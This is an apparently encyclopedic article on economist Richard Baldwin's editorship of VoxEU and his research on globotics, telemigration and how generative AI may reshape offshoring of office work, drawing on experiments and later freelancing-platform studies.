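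During the pandemic CEPR tried something in between with *Covid Economics*, a series of full research papers that editors vetted for quality and relevance. By September 2020 they had published 331 of the 810 papers submitted, so the series was selective, though much less so than a leading journal.

VoxEU is also cheap to run. CEPR spent £125,334 on it in the year to September 2020, or about £110 per column, including payments to the editor-in-chief and copy editors. The site had about 464,000 users a month at the time. It would not need to improve many decisions to be worth the cost, even if nobody can identify which ones.

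### Imitators and the handover

On VoxEU's tenth anniversary, Baldwin named two threats to the site. The first was the growing number of sites "inspired by Vox (to put it diplomatically)", which divided the audience. He was not very worried about them, because he expected most to fail to attract both good authors and readers, and their editors to lose interest. The second was that people increasingly struggled to finish 1,500 words, as social media and video took more of their attention. He had fewer answers to this, but noted that impatience with long texts had helped VoxEU get started, and thought the site should embrace the trend. It had already begun making videos, usually under four minutes long.

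Neither threat had done obvious damage by the time he left. CEPR reported 800,000 page views a month in 2023, well above the 2017 level, although merging its own website with VoxEU's in 2022 had increased traffic. CEPR's *Membership Brochure* (2025) gives the same figure, so either readership had stopped growing or CEPR had not updated the number.

Baldwin stepped down as editor-in-chief at the end of 2025, two years after moving from the Graduate Institute to IMD. In her farewell to him, Weder di Mauro praised him for insisting on evidence over opinion and on clear writing for a broad readership. Baldwin had originally described the audience more narrowly. Antonio Fatás, an economist at the business school INSEAD and a vice president of CEPR, took over in January 2026.

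## From trade in services to AI, and the move to IMD

Baldwin had been writing about AI for several years when he moved to IMD in 2023. He came to the subject through the third of his costs of distance, the cost of bringing people face to face. Goods and know-how were already cheap to move, but most firms still wanted their bookkeepers and paralegals in the building. Baldwin's third unbundling is the separation of office work from the office, which happens when video calls, shared online workspaces and machine translation let a bookkeeper in Nairobi do part of the work of a firm in London.

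AI entered Baldwin's work through translation. Around 2016, programs that learn from large collections of text became much better at translating, so many more foreigners could work for English-speaking clients. The same technique, machine learning, also let software read emails and answer phones, which until then had required a person. Baldwin told Eshe Nelson in *Globots and telemigrants* (2019) that he was tired of hearing about robots every day from people who missed what the technology was doing to globalisation.

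### *The Globotics Upheaval*

In *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019), Baldwin used "globotics" to mean globalisation and automation disrupting service jobs at the same time. The globalisation comes from telemigrants, who live in one country and work remotely for an employer or client in another. "White-collar robots" provide the automation. These are office software such as Amelia, which answered customers' questions for the Swedish bank SEB. Baldwin had employed telemigrants himself at VoxEU, which had cut its editing costs to a fraction of the Geneva price by hiring abroad, according to strategy+business' *Machine learned* (2019).

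The possible savings were large. A table from the book, reproduced in Mirek Tobiáš Hošman's (2020) review for the *Czech Journal of International Relations*, lists monthly take-home pay of $3,370 for an American accountant, $617 for a Polish one and $165 for a Chinese one, in 2005 dollars.

Baldwin expected globotics to go through four stages, which he took from the history of industrialisation. In the transformation, a new technology moves people into different work, as steam moved them from farms to factories. Upheaval follows if old jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. A backlash comes next, and after industrialisation it took forms as different as fascism and the New Deal. In the resolution, governments find ways to spread the gains, and most people end up better off. Computers started a second round by moving workers from factories to offices. Baldwin saw the Brexit vote and Trump's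 election in 2016 as part of its backlash, and thought the third round, globotics, was starting before the second had reached its resolution.

He forecast that software would displace between one in ten and six in ten jobs "over the next few years", a range too wide to be much use for planning. He was clearer about timing, arguing that jobs would disappear faster than new ones appeared because technology firms make money by replacing workers and nobody is in such a hurry to create jobs. He told Nelson that most displaced workers would take worse service jobs rather than stay unemployed, and gave the example of paralegals becoming Uber drivers. He expected workers to demand "shelterism", his name for rules that slow the change down. Baldwin himself called for a Danish-style safety net, which supports and retrains people who lose their jobs but does not stop firms from laying them off.

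A sheltered job has to be safe from both remote foreign workers and software. Cooking and bricklaying can't be done remotely, but Baldwin listed food preparation and construction among the sectors that automation threatened. He thought the safest work was done in person and relied on empathy, creativity or dealing with unfamiliar situations.

Hošman's main objection was that Baldwin looked at these changes only from the rich countries' side, although telemigration would affect the countries that supply the workers quite differently. Wannaphong Durongkaveroj agreed in LSE's review of *The Globotics Upheaval*, and added that telemigrants often lack formal contracts and social security, so the number of new jobs is a poor measure of their quality.

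In *Globotics and Development* (2020), Baldwin and Forslid asked how poor countries would develop if factories needed no workers and many services were freely tradable. They concluded that countries could export cheap labour directly, without first using it to make goods: "think India, not China". They described the paper as a thought-piece based on an extreme case, and it does not settle how good the jobs would be.

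### Counting telemigrants

In 2021 Baldwin and Jonathan Dingel, an economist then at the University of Chicago, tried to estimate how many office jobs might move abroad. Alan Blinder had calculated in 2007 that 22 to 29 per cent of US jobs could be offshored within a decade or two, judging mainly by the nature of each job. Baldwin and Dingel objected in *Telemigration and Development* that a job can be easy to do remotely and still hard to do from abroad. Such jobs tend to depend on language and persuasion. Public relations specialists, for example, can work from home, but their occupation scores 4.96 out of 5 for the importance of English.

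Baldwin and Dingel therefore estimated the number of telemigrants from trade. They treated payments for imported business services as wages and divided the total by the average annual wage. In 2019 the United States bought $11.13 billion of these services from India. At $2.34 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, that comes to 2.38 million telemigrants.

To predict how the number would grow, they used the gravity equation, the standard tool for estimating trade between two countries:

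V = τ^(1−σ) × YE / (ΩP^(1−σ))

V is the value of services that one country sells to another. Y is the total earnings of the seller's teleworkers, and E is what the buyer spends on such work. τ is the cost of trade between the two countries, and σ, which is greater than 1, measures how readily buyers switch suppliers. Ω is the seller's access to all its markets, and P is the price level the buyer faces. Trade therefore grows with the size of both economies and shrinks as trading costs rise.

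Baldwin and Dingel used data for the G20 countries to estimate that 1 per cent more distance goes with about 0.7 per cent less trade in business services. They then considered a technology that cut the effect of distance by a quarter, as if Bangalore, 14,000 kilometres from Palo Alto, were only about as far away as Taipei is. Indian exports to the United States would rise by about 18 per cent on a straight-line approximation, or about 23 per cent using the equation itself. India would gain 420,000 jobs selling to America and 690,000 selling to the EU, in a labour force of roughly half a billion. They concluded that telemigration was "unlikely to be transformative" for most emerging economies. Even tripling the trade would not change that conclusion, and tripling would take about ten years at the 12 per cent annual growth that India and China had achieved since 2005.

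This is hard to reconcile with a book that predicted an upheaval. Baldwin and Dingel knew this, and offered a second model in which a small fall in trading costs has large effects. In the standard gravity model, each fall in trading costs raises exports by a steady proportion, so it has no tipping point. In Baldwin and Dingel's model, rich countries have a huge productivity lead in a few fast-moving services and a modest, nearly uniform lead in everything else, a pattern that looks like a hockey stick on a graph.

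Suppose workers in the rich country earn five times as much as workers in the poor one. They produce 20 times as much in a few specialised services and three times as much in ordinary office work. The ordinary work then costs 60 per cent as much abroad as at home. If working at a distance doubles that cost, it rises to 120 per cent, and firms keep the work at home. If better software means that distance multiplies the cost by only 1.6, it falls to 96 per cent, and all the ordinary work becomes cheaper abroad at once. The rich country gains few new exports, because it was already selling its specialised services. Its relative wages would then fall, which would limit the shift.

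Baldwin and Dingel acknowledged that nobody had yet established whether services follow this pattern. The book describes what might happen if they do. Baldwin was much less guarded with general audiences. In November 2021 he said, "If you can do your job from home, be scared" (quoted in Thier 2023, *Remote work could be why you lose your job*), although his own estimate from that year gave most office workers little reason to be scared.

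In a 2022 essay for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Baldwin explained why he still expected trade in services to grow a lot. Conversable Economist quotes his finding that pay in jobs suited to telework was on average 1,500 per cent higher in the United States than in Colombia. He thought that firms would first offshore "intermediate services", the work they buy to produce something else. Regulations may prevent an American company from hiring a Colombian accountancy firm, but an American accountancy firm can easily give part of its work to Colombian accountants. Every country already has bookkeepers and graphic designers, so none has to build an industry before exporting these services.

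### IMD and generative AI

At IMD Baldwin is again a professor of international economics, and he is also a non-resident fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, according to Traders Union's *Economics, Globalization, and Policy by Richard Baldwin*. IMD says he has recently turned to "a more practical, business-oriented approach" and gives *The Great Convergence* and *The Globotics Upheaval* as examples. He published both years before he arrived, so the change probably came before the move. His work on generative AI since the move is closer to what managers want to know.

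At the World Economic Forum's Growth Summit in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Baldwin said that AI would not take your job but "somebody using AI" would. He was not sure he had coined the line, according to Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024). He compared AI to a lawn mower or a power drill, which makes work easier but still needs an operator.

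He developed the idea in IMD's *AI's new skills twist* (2024). Senior professionals earn a lot because they have seen many cases and recognise patterns in them. AI learns such patterns from data and makes them available to people with less experience. A nurse using it could take over some of a doctor's tasks, and new "middle jobs" would appear between the two professions. Baldwin had already predicted such jobs in 2019, but he now expected displacement to be small. Farm and factory machines had narrowed pay gaps before 1970 by making manual workers more productive, and computers had then widened them. He expected generative AI to narrow them again.

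He gave his reasons in a talk that December, *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation* (2024). He said that generative AI "does not work on its own", and that all firms will use it, as they use Microsoft Office. He also argued that a factory that makes a standard toaster faster may need fewer workers, but an office writing a report about marketing toasters always leaves some tasks undone to meet the deadline, and will use any time it saves to do them. He asked his audience whether laptops and smartphones had let them finish work earlier. Baldwin called his argument about offices a conjecture, and an example he gave in July shows its weak point. He wrote that one copy editor with AI might do the work of a whole team. The others would then keep their jobs only if their employer had enough other work for them.

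### The freelancer experiment

Baldwin's most direct evidence comes from an experiment with his IMD colleague Michael Wade and Benjamin Bjerkan-Wade. They hired 200 university-educated online workers, half American and half South African, and had half of each group use generative AI. Each worker drafted an email, devised an advertising concept and analysed sales data. The researchers used a rubric and language-processing software to score the answers for qualities such as professionalism and technical accuracy, and recorded how long the work took.

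The Americans scored higher on every task, with and without AI. AI raised both groups' average scores, but the South Africans' rose more, so the gap narrowed. The team then paid American professionals to guess which of the 600 answers came from Americans. They were right 60 per cent of the time for answers written without AI, but did no better than chance for answers written with it. Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025) published the results in January 2025 in *Gen AI Changes the Value Proposition of Foreign Remote Workers*, a digital article for *Harvard Business Review*.

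Baldwin concluded that AI makes foreign and domestic workers closer substitutes because it narrows the difference in quality but not the difference in pay. In the invented example above, AI that cut the rich country's lead in ordinary office work from three times to 2.4 times would also reduce the cost abroad to 96 per cent, even if remote work became no easier.

The experiment supports the claim about quality, but the difference was modest to begin with. Even without AI, the judges were barely better at telling the two nationalities apart than random guessing, which would be right half the time. The tasks were also short, and an employer may care more about whether a remote worker is reliable over many months. The experiment had no group in which AI did the tasks alone. If AI alone had matched the South Africans who used it, employers would have had little reason to hire workers of either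 nationality.

### The 2026 talks

By 2026 Baldwin had made this spread of skills central to his forecast for trade. Large language models are trained on the work of the best-paid professionals, and anyone can then use them for a modest monthly fee. In Bangkok in May, he summed this up as "Trained on the Best; Given to the Rest" and predicted "Bangalores galore", many more cities exporting office work as Bangalore does. In another talk that year, summarized by the business advisory firm IMA India, he named Nairobi, Bogotá, Quito and Cape Town as candidates. He warned Indian executives that speech translation would erode the advantage India gets from its English speakers.

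In the same talk he said AI would destroy job descriptions more than jobs. Some occupations would shrink painfully, with women more exposed, but total employment would adjust as it had before. Whether a given occupation shrinks depends on demand. If AI halves the labour needed for a contract and clients then buy twice as many contracts, the number of jobs stays the same.

He also warned of a "Holy Cow" moment. People overestimate a new technology at first, relax when little happens, and then discover that it has advanced further than they planned for. He thought AI's capacity to improve itself made this more likely, because progress might outpace the straight-line forecasts that businesses use. This warning repeats the worry about speed in *The Globotics Upheaval* and is in tension with his confidence about employment. Past adjustments took decades, so they are a weaker guide if the technology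 is accelerating. Apart from this warning and his earlier discussion of rules to protect jobs, Baldwin does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or regulation.

### Offshoring or automation

The 2024 claim that generative AI does not work on its own quickly became outdated. AI agents, which carry out a long series of steps without further instructions, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2026, Baldwin made the more careful claim that if a job still needs a human in the loop, it may pay to put that human in a low-wage country. Most of his case for offshoring depends on that condition, because a firm that no longer needs the human saves the foreign wage as well as the domestic one.

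But more capable AI would not necessarily reduce offshoring. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (May 2026) summarises research by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs on two cases. If AI has only basic knowledge, emerging economies can use it for routine work and move their best people to harder problems, so they export less routine work. If AI has expert knowledge, rich countries, which have most of the data centres, specialise further in hard problems and need more routine work from abroad. But that assumes people still do the routine work. Their research also suggests that AI able to work alone may replace the least knowledgeable workers, the group Baldwin expected to gain most.

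The best evidence so far comes from freelancing websites, and it counts against his forecast. In *Automation without Borders*, Betai and Chen (2026) studied more than 2,700 skills on a large international platform from 2022 to 2024. They compared skills that AI can perform well with skills it cannot, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. For a skill with average exposure to AI, AI reduced the number of contracts going to developing countries by 34 per cent, but they found no such effect for developed countries. They measured exposure crudely, by asking an AI model how well AI could do each task, but random errors in such a measure would usually hide an effect rather than create one.

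Betai and Chen also found that the quality of work rose among freelancers who had low ratings before ChatGPT, as Baldwin would expect. NUS's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) describes Cao and Li's study of the freelancing site Upwork, in which ChatGPT helped non-native English speakers compete with native speakers. So there is decent support for the claim that AI levels skills, but much less for the next step in Baldwin's argument, that firms will then send more work abroad. Levelling also did not make earnings more equal on Betai and Chen's platform, where the top 1 per cent of workers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points.

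*Disruption without Dividend* (2026), by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, raises a further difficulty for his prediction that AI will narrow the income gap between countries. The study found that developing economies have fewer jobs exposed to automation than rich ones and about as many that AI could assist, but poor digital infrastructure may prevent them from using that assistance. The ILO, which produced the study with the World Bank, warned that disruption could arrive before the gains. Baldwin had partly allowed for this in Markus' Academy's *The 3rd Big Shift in Globalization* (2024), where he said service-led growth was limited to middle-income countries because it requires computers, stable electricity and a good internet connection.
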